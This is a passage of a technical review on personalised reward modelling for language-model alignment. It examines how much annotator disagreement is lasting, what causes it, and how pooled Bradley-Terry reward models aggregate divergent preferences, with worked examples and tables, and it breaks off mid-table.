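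Lee and colleagues report that their variational method beat every baseline, including a pooled model, on PRISM, the Reddit summaries and PersonalLLM. The people in PersonalLLM are simulated, and a setting controls how much their preferences vary. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, instead of using frozen embeddings from a large reward model. They shared datasets with LoRe but may have preprocessed them differently. As with the other gains, the improvement over the pooled model may not come from information about the individual, because this method also changes the loss function and the shared features.

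### Larger gains with P-GenRM

Zhang and colleagues report the largest gains on real people. They tested P-GenRM on data from PRISM and from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Both datasets came from PersonalRewardBench, whose creators had filtered the data for challenging examples where personalisation seemed likely to help. The benchmark is separate from LoRe's code, and none of the accuracies is near the 98% that the fault in that code produced.

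With an 8-billion-parameter base model, P-GenRM predicted 65.3% of PRISM choices, compared with 63.3% for the pooled model. On Chatbot Arena, it predicted 72.7%, compared with 67.2% for the pooled model. The Arena figures each have a standard error of about 2 points. With a 70-billion-parameter base model, the gain on Arena fell to 2.3 points, which is about the size of its standard error.

The pooled model was a poor baseline for P-GenRM. It outputs a score directly, while P-GenRM first writes out its reasoning, which it learned to do partly from examples by OpenAI's o3 model. The pooled model was also trained on unfiltered data. Either difference could affect accuracy even without information about the person.

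SynthesizeMe, another method in the same tests, allows a closer comparison. It uses a language model to write a persona from someone's past choices, then gives that persona to a fine-tuned reward model. Its accuracy on PRISM differed from the pooled reward model's by −0.4 points with the smaller base model and +0.3 with the larger one. On Arena, the differences were +2.6 and +0.9. None of these differences is clearly larger than chance could produce. Cai and colleagues also found no gain from SynthesizeMe on PRISM, where both it and the pooled model reached 64.4% accuracy.

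P-GenRM seems to use the histories it receives. When Zhang and colleagues scored responses using only the preferences of eight similar people, accuracy fell to 57.7% on PRISM and 66.9% on Arena. But the PRISM figure is 5.6 points below the pooled model's, so much of the drop probably comes from harm from a wrong history or a change of topic, as in the earlier study of news articles.

On Arena, P-GenRM's accuracy was 59.8% with one past choice, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. A third choice is unlikely to reveal so much more about a person than the second or fourth. A separate model was trained for each number of choices, so differences in training may explain part of the jump between two and three.

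Averaging 16 scores based on the person's own choices with 8 based on similar people's raised accuracy further, to 68.1% on PRISM and 75.9% on Arena. Averaging also smooths out randomness in the written judgements, so a pooled model that wrote its reasoning might improve with averaging too. The most useful missing baseline is P-GenRM trained the same way but without any personal history.

### How much people disagree before any fitting

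Personalisation can't help much where people already agree. Dong and colleagues measured disagreement in three datasets. They call a comparison controversial if people don't all make the same choice, and highly controversial if at least 30% disagree with the majority. They also counted how often the majority vote matches each person's choice.

| Dataset | People | Controversial | Highly controversial | Majority matches each person |
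|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 100% | 98% | 51 to 59% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 reward models | 87% | 16% | 33 to 93% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 5 real | 49% | 27% | 81 to 87% |

The benefit of personalisation followed the same pattern and was largest on P-SOUPS, whose creators gave its simulated annotators opposing tastes. On the Reddit summaries, every method except prompting with past examples performed about equally well.

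The 81 to 87% for Reddit overstates agreement a little, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. Five people choosing at random would each match the majority 69% of the time. If we assume that all five annotators judged every pair, the shares in the table imply that 51% of pairs were unanimous, 22% split four to one, and 27% split three to two. People would then match the majority 85% of the time on average, which fits the reported range. A fairer measure compares each person with the majority of the other four, with ties settled by a coin flip, and gives 77% agreement.

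Two of these annotators would differ on 0.22 × 0.4 + 0.27 × 0.6, or 25%, of pairs. How much of this disagreement lasts depends on their self-consistency, which Dong and colleagues list as unknown. The identity for lasting disagreement gives three possibilities:

| Annotators agree with themselves | Share of variance from lasting disagreement |
|---|---|
| 75% of the time | 0% |
| 80% of the time | 20% |
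| 90% of the time | 60% |

Dong and colleagues think human consistency probably doesn't exceed 90%. If it is nearer 75%, these summaries contain no stable differences between annotators for a personal model to learn.

Predicting shared preferences better may improve accuracy more than personalisation does. Cai and colleagues' pooled model predicted 68% of choices on the summaries, about nine points below the estimated 77% for predictions from the other annotators' votes. This gap is approximate because the two figures come from different groups of annotators, but it is much larger than the gain of about one point from personal weights.

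### Why polarised ratings don't show consistent differences

As with an even split between two responses, polarised ratings of one response don't show that the population has two lasting camps. Polarised ratings of many responses don't show it either. Suppose ten people rate many responses, and every response gets five ratings of 1 and five of 5. At least three populations would produce these ratings:

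| Population | Same person, same response | Two people, across responses | Can past ratings predict new ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same five people always side together | Always the same rating | Agree always or never | Yes |
| Each person's ratings are random | Same rating about half the time | Agree about 44% of the time | No |
| Each person's ratings are stable, but the sides change unpredictably | Always the same rating | Agree about 44% of the time | No |

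The 44% is slightly below half because each person has four others on their side and five on the opposite side.

In the last population, people have lasting tastes, which a retest would show. But a reward function fitted to one person's past ratings would fail on new responses, because nothing about one response predicts who will like the next. Real tastes are probably less arbitrary, but someone's opinion of a particular joke or political claim may reveal little about their other opinions. A dataset can therefore contain a lot of lasting disagreement and still offer no gain from personalisation.

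For the same reason, a model can learn to predict polarised ratings without learning anything about individuals. Lee and colleagues point out that distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of possible rewards for each response, doesn't personalise those rewards. To look for groups of like-minded people, an analyst should check whether some pairs agree much more often than others across many responses. With 20 shared responses and random ratings, two people's agreement rate would have a standard error of about 11 points, so rates from 22% to 66% would be consistent with chance.

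### What could reconcile the results

Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate results on real people from results on simulated ones. Simulated people have strong, consistent tastes that apply to every prompt, and their creators often make one person's tastes conflict with another's. A result on simulated people shows that a method can learn such differences, but not that real annotators have them.

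The measured gain from personal information also depends on which comparisons are included. Barreto and colleagues removed comparisons with little disagreement from their test with reward models, and PersonalRewardBench keeps examples that seem personalisable. Eldagla and colleagues did neither. If personal information adds 5 points on the 20% of comparisons where tastes differ and nothing on the rest, a filtered dataset could show a 5-point gain, while the full dataset would show 1 point.

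The choice of baseline could explain most of the remaining gap between zero and one point. The shared part of a personalised model often differs from the pooled baseline in its loss function, features or starting point. Eldagla and colleagues avoided this problem by removing the personal parts from an otherwise unchanged model. Their comparison is the most direct test of whether the personal parts help, and it is the one that showed no benefit.

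P-GenRM may also detect preferences that a linear function of frozen embeddings can't represent. For example, someone might want short answers to factual questions and long ones to personal questions. A language model could infer this from a few past choices, while a linear model would need a feature that combines length with the type of question. If so, the null result and at least part of P-GenRM's gain would both be real.

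People's reward functions can differ substantially even if fitting one to each person predicts their choices only slightly better than a pooled function does. Suppose annotators repeat 70% of their choices when shown the same pairs again, and the pooled function's scores have a correlation of 0.9 with each person's true scores. If people's deviations from the pooled function are unrelated to each other, two people's true scores have a correlation of 0.81, so they order 20% of pairs differently. Under the normal approximation, the pooled function predicts 74% of a person's choices and their own true function predicts 78%. A function estimated from a hundred comparisons would capture only part of that gain of about four points.

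Researchers could test which explanation is right by training a P-GenRM-style model on Community Alignment, without filtering for disagreement. They could compare how well it performs with each person's own history, how well it performs with a matched stranger's history, and how well a separately trained version performs with no history. If the model performs best with a person's own history, the linear model missed real individual preferences.

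## Telling differences of value from differences of style and interpretation

Suppose an annotator nearly always picks the shorter of two responses. That preference would still appear after a retest and a correction for estimation error, so it counts as lasting disagreement with anyone who likes long answers, but it is weak evidence about the annotator's values. Two people's reward functions can also be reliably far apart because one took "helpful" to mean informative and the other comforting. A developer needs to know why two annotators differ, since clearer instructions can fix a misunderstanding but not a disagreement about religion.

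### What people seem to disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and marked each preference as significant or slight. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored the responses in about 12,000 pairs for helpfulness on a five-point scale, and the researchers took the difference between two scores as a preference. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, unless everyone's preference was slight or absent. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged, or about 31% overall.

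The researchers developed a list of ten causes of disagreement, grouped into four classes, from 100 examples of diverging annotations in each dataset. An example can have several causes, so each column adds up to about 160%.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
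| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, one refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotators' errors, and that factors such as complexity, verbosity and underspecified prompts play a part in more than 75% of them. In MultiPref, those three factors cover at most 68% of disagreements, and only if they never overlap, so the 75% must include other factors, such as format.

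The method can't establish that tastes matter more than errors. The researchers inferred the causes from the prompts and responses, without asking the annotators. When three of the researchers labelled 50 new examples from each dataset, they agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A bigger problem is that the "errors" class covers mistakes in the responses, and no category covers slips by annotators. If an annotator clicked the wrong button on a pair with one long and one short response, the researchers would probably put the pair under verbosity. It would help to apply the same labels to pairs on which annotators agreed. If those pairs differ in length just as often, length doesn't explain why annotators disagreed on the others.

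The list is still a useful set of candidate explanations, and it shows how much the causes of disagreement depend on the prompts. Safety and the two refusal categories are probably the causes closest to values. They affect between 20% and 41% of the disagreements in MultiPref, depending on how much they overlap, but only 4% in HelpSteer2. Some of MultiPref's prompts come from a dataset Anthropic built to study harmlessness, which may explain much of the gap.

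### Two readings of one word

A question is measurement invariant if it measures the same thing in everyone who answers it. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which may not be invariant because one annotator may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another actionable. Some developers have deliberately left the interpretation of such criteria to annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes Anthropic's researchers, who wrote in 2022 that they "simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit".

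A retest can't reveal that annotators interpret the question differently, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" may agree with themselves perfectly. The fitted reward function then accurately describes what that person finds informative. If another person reads "helpful" as "comforting", a difference between their reward functions is weak evidence that they want different things from an assistant.

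Differential item functioning analysis can detect such readings by looking for questions that someone answers differently from what their other answers predict. Suppose annotators say whether each response is accurate, whether it is kind, whether it gives the user something to do, and whether it is helpful. A Rasch model, a standard tool for analysing tests and questionnaires, can then take the form

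log odds of "yes" = level of the response − difficulty of the question − severity of the annotator − μ

where μ is an extra term for one annotator on one question. If the other terms predict log odds of 1, the annotator should call the response helpful 73% of the time. If they actually do so 27% of the time, the log odds are −1 and μ is 2.

*Rating the Raters* (2026) uses terms like μ to compare language models with human raters of hate speech. The models applied the overall label "hate speech" more readily than their other answers predicted. Their largest disagreements with people suggested that they also read the questionnaire's severe items more literally than the human raters did.

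A large μ shows that a question works differently for someone, but not why. An annotator who thinks "helpful" means "kind" could have the same μ as one who understands the intended meaning but gives kindness more weight. To tell these cases apart, the collectors can define the criterion and ask again. If two annotators who disagreed now agree once "helpful" is defined as "gives correct information the user can act on", they were probably reading the word differently before.

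Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest cognitive interviews, in which people explain how they understand a question, and factor analysis across populations. Factor analysis could show, for example, that helpfulness ratings correlate with accuracy in one country and with politeness in another. Interviews are easier to try first, because a dozen people may be enough to reveal an ambiguity the research team had missed.

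### Changing the format of the question

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students judge pairs of responses to 720 prompts, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Two students judged each pair, each using two formats at different times. In one format, they rated the quality of each response from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better response or said that neither was better. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

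A student's ratings and choices implied the same preference only 60% of the time. Two students using the choice format agreed 59% of the time, so changing the format altered the answers about as much as changing the person. The gap is larger in weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and penalizes a switch between A and B more than a switch to "neither". Weighted kappa was 0.50 for one student across formats and 0.40 for two students using the choice format.

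Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the formats may measure different things. But nobody repeated a format, so the 60% includes ordinary inconsistency. The small retest of AI responses described earlier, which also allowed a neutral answer, found 68% agreement when the format stayed the same.

The students also tended to disagree about different prompts in each format. The size of their disagreement correlated at only 0.2 between the two formats, and the overlap between the most contested items was 0.25. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that difficulty depends more on the experimental design than on the items. I don't think this follows, because two answers are a very noisy measure of how contested an item is. Suppose people disagree 20% of the time on half the items and 60% of the time on the other half, whatever the format. The disagreement rate then has a variance of 0.04 across items, while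 a single yes-or-no record of disagreement has a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If the answers in the two formats are independent, the correlation is 0.04/0.24, or about 0.17, even though the format has no effect.

The safest approach is to collect a few dozen judgements in a second format. If two annotators differ in only one format, the difference may reflect how they use a five-point scale more than what they value.

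### Naming the directions along which people differ

An analyst can regress each person's choices on features with plain-language labels. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, find the features automatically. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes the difference between two responses' embeddings using about four out of 32 features. A language model then looks at pairs with high values of a feature and proposes a description such as "uses emojis", and the researchers keep descriptions that also fit other pairs. For each feature they fit

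P(A over B) = σ(α + β_h z + γℓ)

where z is the difference in the feature, ℓ is the difference in length, and β_h is person h's slope. They assume that slopes follow a normal distribution across people, whose standard deviation τ measures how much people differ on the feature. Including ℓ prevents a general liking for long responses from passing as a liking for some feature that long responses tend to have.

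In Community Alignment, people differed most over paragraphs versus bulleted lists, with a τ of 0.42. The second most divisive feature, with a τ of 0.22, was also about layout, namely whether the assistant answers a request for a draft in prose or with an outline. Most people preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. If the slopes are normally distributed, this implies an average of about −0.38. Someone one standard deviation above that average is almost indifferent, with a slope of 0.04. For someone one standard deviation below it, each standard deviation increase in "paragraphs instead of lists" cuts the odds of choosing a response by more than half.

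Fitting a personal slope for this one feature to 16 of a person's conversations improved AUC, a measure of ranking accuracy, by up to 1.1% on their other conversations. Eldagla and colleagues found no benefit from personal weights in the same dataset, whether each person had one weight or twenty. Movva and colleagues may have done better because they personalised only the feature on which people differed most. So the clearest individual difference seems to be about bullet points, even though the dataset was designed to vary values.

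A feature's label can be misleading about what annotators value. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 percentage points lower, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the prompt. An annotator with a strongly negative slope on this feature may care about the environment and still dislike reading about it in a restaurant recommendation.

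The features may also change when the analyst retrains the autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that only 30% of the 131,000 features in one autoencoder recurred when training started from different random values. A set of 32 features may be more stable, and the analyst can easily check this by training several times. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) avoids autoencoders by having a language model write principles that explain the choices. Movva and colleagues found that this produced fewer statistically significant preferences than their own method.

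### Comparing reward directions with concept directions

If the reward is linear in an embedding, the analyst can compare its weights with the direction of a named concept. To find the direction for "confidence", Eldagla and colleagues had a language model write confident and unconfident responses, then subtracted the average unconfident embedding from the average confident one. They compared the population's reward direction with eleven concept directions, and seven of the cosines were larger than random directions would likely produce. They did not interpret individual directions on the real data, where the personal parts had shown no benefit.

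They then generated six concepts a second time, with the same instructions but a different language model. If the directions depended only on the concepts, the cosine between each concept's two directions would be close to 1.

| Concept | Cosine between the two versions |
|---|---|
| Creativity | 0.95 |
| Formatting | 0.93 |
| Diversity | 0.83 |
| Fluency | 0.78 |
| Confidence | 0.76 |
| Repetition | −0.25 |
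| Mean | 0.67 |

A concept's direction can depend on which model wrote the example texts. For repetition, the directions from two models' texts were somewhat opposite, although both sets of texts looked correct to the researchers. An annotator could therefore seem to like repetition according to one version and dislike it according to the other. Too few examples can't explain the differences, because directions from two halves of the same model's texts had cosines of 0.85 to 0.99. The other concepts were fairly stable, with a mean cosine of 0.85 between versions. But the reward direction's cosines with the concepts were only about 0.03 to 0.08, small enough for changes like these to matter. Switching models made the result for diversity indistinguishable from chance.

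Different names can also refer to nearly the same direction. "Safety" and "values" had a cosine of 0.98 in the original set of eleven, so finding that someone cares about safety but not values would be meaningless. Eldagla and colleagues recommend reporting which model wrote the texts or averaging over several models. It would also help to correlate the scores that the reward function and the concept direction give to real responses, since cosines between weights can be misleading.

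### Asking people for their reasons

Written explanations offer a check that doesn't depend on embeddings. Movva and colleagues had a language model compare 5,000 annotators' explanations from Community Alignment with the features active in each pair. At least one of the four active features matched the explanation in 60.4% of cases. The rate expected by chance, measured with four random inactive features, was 33.3%, so the active features capture some of what people say.

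In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) let people correct the inferences directly. A language model first proposed ten named dimensions for each subject, such as privacy for moral dilemmas or suspense for films. Each participant then made 20 choices. After each choice, some participants could keep or remove three preferences that the model had inferred, while others could change the strength of the preferences on a five-level scale.

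| Feedback | Change in accuracy, moral dilemmas | Change in accuracy, films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Change the strength | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

In all four cases, participants preferred the summary of their tastes that used their feedback, even in the one case where the feedback didn't improve predictions. So when someone agrees that a description fits them, that is weak evidence that it explains their choices. The method may be harder to apply to chatbots. Fifteen named dimensions covered only 6% of the variation between AI responses, while ten dimensions covered about 15% for moral dilemmas or films. Wojtowicz and colleagues also didn't test the chatbot dimensions on people.

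### How much country and demographic group explain

Annotators' past ratings usually predict their new ratings much better than their demographic group does. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) reports that training language models with annotators' gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve predictions of how individuals would rate subjective texts. Training on the individuals' own past ratings improved predictions by a relatively large margin. Other attributes, such as religion or politics, might predict ratings better than these four.

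A large difference between groups can explain little of the variation in labels. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), the odds that Black annotators would label a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those of White annotators. Differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variance, leaving at most 8% for demographics and everything else. If the 92% comes from the usual calculation for a logistic model, the tweet effects have a standard deviation of about 6 on the log-odds scale. An odds ratio of 5.5 is a shift of 1.7 on that scale, which matters only for borderline tweets.

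Safety judgements may be an exception. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) cites earlier work in which demographics were a useful predictor and another study in which individual moral values played a role. But *DICES Dataset* (2023), which collected over 2.5 million safety ratings from diverse raters, acknowledges more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from rater error and poor task design.

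People's values don't divide neatly by country either. In the survey of 15,000 people by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, every country had a substantial share of people in each of the four combinations of traditional or secular values with survival or self-expression values. But most people were near the middle, and only 70% of the 20 prompts concerned these two dimensions, so each person's position on a dimension rests on about seven answers if the prompts were evenly divided. If people chose at random among responses scored 0, 0.5 and 1, their averages would have a standard deviation of 0.15, so chance alone would put some people in every combination. Comparing two halves of each person's answers would show how much of the variation within countries is real.

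### One disagreement and six explanations

Suppose a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Response A is a long, warm paragraph expressing hope that the user's faith will bring them strength. Response B is a short list of practical steps and doesn't mention religion. Two annotators, Ana and Ben, have to choose the more helpful response. Ana picks A and Ben picks B.

| Explanation | What happened | Observation that would support it |
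|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency | One of them had no firm preference or misclicked | That person's answer often changes when the question is repeated |
| Style | Ana likes long paragraphs and Ben likes short lists | They agree once both responses have the same length and layout |
| Reading of the criterion | Ana took "helpful" to mean comforting, and Ben took it to mean practical | They agree about which response is more comforting and which is more practical, and make the same choice once "helpful" has a definition |
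| Reading of the prompt | Ana imagined a death, and Ben imagined a lost job | They agree once the user says what they lost |
| Relevance | Ben has nothing against religious comfort but thinks A assumes too much about the user | Ben switches to A when the user mentions their church |
| Value | They disagree about whether an assistant should offer religious comfort | They still disagree after all these changes, and on other prompts where religion is relevant |

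Several of these explanations could be true at once. Repeating the original question can't separate style from value, because A is both longer and more religious than B. The collectors could instead write four responses to each of several prompts: long and religious, long and secular, short and religious, and short and secular, all in the same layout. If Ana picks the religious response in 80% of comparisons between equally long responses, but the longer response in only 50% of comparisons between equally religious ones, her preference is about religion rather than length. With 25 comparisons of each kind, the standard errors would be about 8 and 10 percentage points.

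## Working out what the spread does to a pooled reward model

When people want different responses, giving everyone the same one leaves some of them with a response they like less, even if developers pick the best single response. A pooled reward model can add to this loss by scoring a worse response highest. Calculating the two losses separately helps developers choose a remedy, because personalisation can reduce the loss from sharing a response, while a different pooling method can correct a poor choice of shared response.

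### The value of knowing who is asking

Barreto and colleagues describe a game in which a player picks one of two responses, and scores a point if a randomly drawn person chooses the same one. Write z for a person's probability of choosing A over B, and z̄ for its average across people. A player who doesn't know who will be drawn can do no better than always pick the more popular response. A player who knows can pick whichever response that person usually chooses. The difference in their average scores is

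value of knowing = average of max(z, 1 − z) − max(z̄, 1 − z̄)

Suppose 60% of people choose A over B with probability 0.9, and the other 40% do so with probability 0.2. The pooled rate for A is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, so a pooled model that always predicts A has an accuracy of 0.62. Predicting A for the first group and B for the second raises accuracy to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.86, a gain of 0.24.

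| Population | Best single response | Knowing the person | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% choose A with probability 0.9, 40% with 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.24 |
| Everyone chooses A with probability 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 |
| 60% choose A with probability 0.9, 40% with 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0 |

The first two populations produce the same pooled data. People in the third differ a good deal, but they all lean towards A, so knowing who is asking never changes the player's pick. The gain comes entirely from people who lean against the majority.

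Nobody observes z directly, but repeated questions put a ceiling on the gain. With μ for the average preference and τ for lasting disagreement, as before,

value of knowing ≤ (√(μ² + τ) − |μ|) / 2

In the earlier example with a 70/30 split, μ is 0.4. Knowing who is asking could add at most 19 percentage points of agreement if τ is 0.44, and at most 10 if τ is 0.20.

The gain on real data may be much smaller. In Community Alignment, people differed most over paragraphs versus bulleted lists. Their slopes on this feature averaged about −0.38, with a standard deviation of 0.42. If the slopes are normally distributed and two responses differ by one standard deviation on this feature but are otherwise equal, always picking the list would match 59% of choices, and predicting from each person's slope would match 61%.

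### When the pooled choice and the average reward disagree

The game counts choices, not how much people care. Suppose 65% of people prefer A by 1.5 units of reward and 35% prefer B by 4. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they choose A with probabilities of 0.82 and 0.02, so the pooled rate for A is

0.65 × 0.82 + 0.35 × 0.02 = 0.54

and a pooled model scores A higher. But the average reward difference is 0.65 × 1.5 − 0.35 × 4 = −0.425, which favours B. This average only makes sense if everyone's rewards are on a common scale, which choices alone can't establish.

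The two measures disagree because choice probabilities level off as preferences get stronger. If the 35% preferred B by 40 units instead of 4, the average would fall to about −13, but the pooled rate would fall only from 0.538 to 0.531.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a college admissions chatbot whose customers mostly have high incomes. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on all customers' pooled choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which slightly helps most customers and badly hurts the few who need the money.

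*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) derives how much each person influences a pooled linear reward. If the differences in features between responses follow a normal distribution, the pooled weights are proportional to the average of everyone's weights after each person's weights are multiplied by an influence factor. This factor is the average of p(1 − p) over comparisons, where p is the person's probability of choosing the first response, so it is largest for people whose choices are close to random.

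With a single feature that has a standard deviation of 1, the factor is about 0.177 for someone with a weight of 1.5 and 0.091 for someone with a weight of −4. If 65% of people have the first weight and 35% the second, the pooled weight has the same sign as

0.65 × 0.177 × 1.5 − 0.35 × 0.091 × 4 = +0.045

while the average weight is −0.425.

Aouad and colleagues overstate the effect when they conclude that pooled fitting ignores the people who care most. Under their own assumptions, people with very strong preferences still have influence, because the factor shrinks no faster than the weight grows. The product of the two levels off at about 0.40, and someone with a weight of 4 already contributes 0.36, so feeling even more strongly adds almost nothing to a person's influence.

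### Pooled models rank by Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a pooled Bradley-Terry model ranks more than two responses by Borda count. A response's Borda count is the probability that a random person chooses it over a random alternative. The proof assumes unlimited data, that all pairs are compared equally often, and that the model can give each response any score. It doesn't require people's own choices to follow the Bradley-Terry model.

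*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the rule with five people choosing a colour. Two prefer red to green and green to blue, and three prefer blue to red and red to green. Across all the pairs, red gets 7 votes, blue 6 and green 2. Red wins, although three of the five people rank blue first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that, under this rule, annotators may gain by misreporting their preferences. If the three people who like blue pretend to like red least, red falls to 4 votes, green rises to 5, and blue wins with 6.

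Borda count can also favour responses that nobody likes much. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* describes three equal groups judging summaries:

| Summary | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests this mechanism may help explain why some assistants give bland, safe answers. The effect is tiny in this example, where people choose the medium summary over either alternative only 50.3% of the time.

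A more practical problem is that the ranking depends on which responses the collectors happened to compare. If one Bradley-Terry model describes everyone, the choice of pairs affects only precision. Pooled choices fit such a model under the same condition as one person's choices. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), the condition is that the odds for A over C equal the odds for A over B times the odds for B over C.

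Mixing different people usually breaks this rule. Suppose half of all people give A, B and C rewards of 4, 2 and 0, and the other half are indifferent. The pooled odds are about 2.2 for A over B and for B over C, which would imply odds of 5.0 for A over C, but the actual odds are 2.9. No single set of scores fits all three pairs, so the fitted scores are a compromise that depends on how often each pair appears.

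*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives an example in which two equal groups assign three responses rewards of (6, 1, 4) and (3, 9, 4), so the second response has the highest average. The pooled model ranks the second response highest when the third makes up 2% of the alternatives, but ranks the first highest when the third makes up 4%, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

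The researchers also estimated rewards for political groups from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. For 306 of the questions, changing how often each option appeared as an alternative could change the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could change the winner. These estimates come from how groups answered multiple-choice questions, so they don't show how often the problem affects comparisons of AI responses.

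Requiring the reward to be linear in a fixed set of features can make the ranking worse. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows that the fitted model can then violate clear majorities even when every pair is equally common. It can even rank one response below another that everyone likes less. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) restates the theorem and says this applies to a broad class of loss functions, including the usual Bradley-Terry loss. It can't happen in the setting Siththaranjan and colleagues study, where each response can have any score.

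### What anonymous answers can't reveal about the average

You can't tell from anonymous choices which response has the higher average reward. In the 65/35 example, people would also choose A 54% of the time if everyone preferred A by 0.15 units. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves this for any continuous relationship between reward differences and choice probabilities, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a version for people who never make mistakes.

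If choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and every comparison has an answer from each type of annotator, the unanimous answers alone reveal the average reward difference. Suppose there are two equally large types, one preferring A by 1.5 and the other preferring B by 4. Both choose A with probability 0.82 × 0.018 = 0.015, and both choose B with probability 0.18 × 0.98 = 0.18. Among unanimous answers, the log odds of A over B are −2.5, exactly the sum of the two reward differences and twice their average.

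Unfortunately, the two types agree only 19% of the time. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that with more than three types, if a loss function trains the assistant directly and reliably finds the best average, it must discard the comparisons on which types disagree. The practical alternative is to fit a reward model to each type, average their scores and use the averages to relabel the data. So per-person reward models can improve a pooled model even if the assistant treats everyone alike, as long as the models' scores share a scale.

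*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much average reward a method can lose when answers are anonymous. It defines a method's distortion as the best achievable average reward divided by the average reward the method achieves, in the population where this ratio is largest. It assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that everyone's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with the same β, a number that multiplies reward differences. With β = 5, someone chooses a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 about 99% of the time.

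Suppose 20% of people give one special response a reward of 1 and every other response 0. The remaining 80% give the special response 0 and every other response 0.1. With β = 5, the special response wins almost exactly half of its comparisons:

0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.378 = 0.50

All other pairs are ties. If each person answers one question, the data look like coin flips, and no method can find the special response among many others. Its average reward is 0.2, compared with 0.08 for each of the others, so choosing one of them instead reduces the average reward by a factor of 2.5.

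Gölz and colleagues prove that, with one comparison per person and enough responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

however many people answer. This is 1.08 for β = 1, 2.53 for β = 5 and 5.00 for β = 10. The limit also applies when people answer several questions, for any method that gives little weight to a response that loses to every other one. That includes pooled Bradley-Terry fitting.

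Nash learning from human feedback attains this limit. It searches for a mix of responses that no other mix beats on average in pairwise choices. Pooled Bradley-Terry fitting has a worse guarantee, since its distortion is at least roughly β when β is large. If training must also keep the assistant close to its starting point, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. The proof uses a case where annotators mostly compare responses with one the assistant rarely gives.

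Real populations can be far from the worst case. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, simulated choices from people's own ratings of four coffees. Under Nash learning, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.28. It fell to 1.08 when the recommendation could depend on a person's groups.

### How many repeated answers it takes

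Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, calculate how many times each person must judge the same pair before an analyst can rank options by average reward. They use the same model as Gölz and colleagues, with a known β, and assume that repeated answers are independent given the person and the task. Δ is the smallest gap between two options' average rewards.

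The obvious method estimates each person's reward difference, limits it to the possible range and averages the results. The limit biases the estimates, so the number of repeats has to grow at least as fast as 1/Δ². Better methods need a number that grows only with log(1/Δ), and Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this rate. One of the better methods gives a person who chose A in w of d answers an estimated reward difference of

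(H_w − H_{d−w}) / β, where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H_0 = 0

In the 65/35 example, where β is 1 and the true average is −0.425, the expected estimate changes with the number of answers per person as follows:

| Answers per person | Expected estimate | Response favoured |
|---|---|---|
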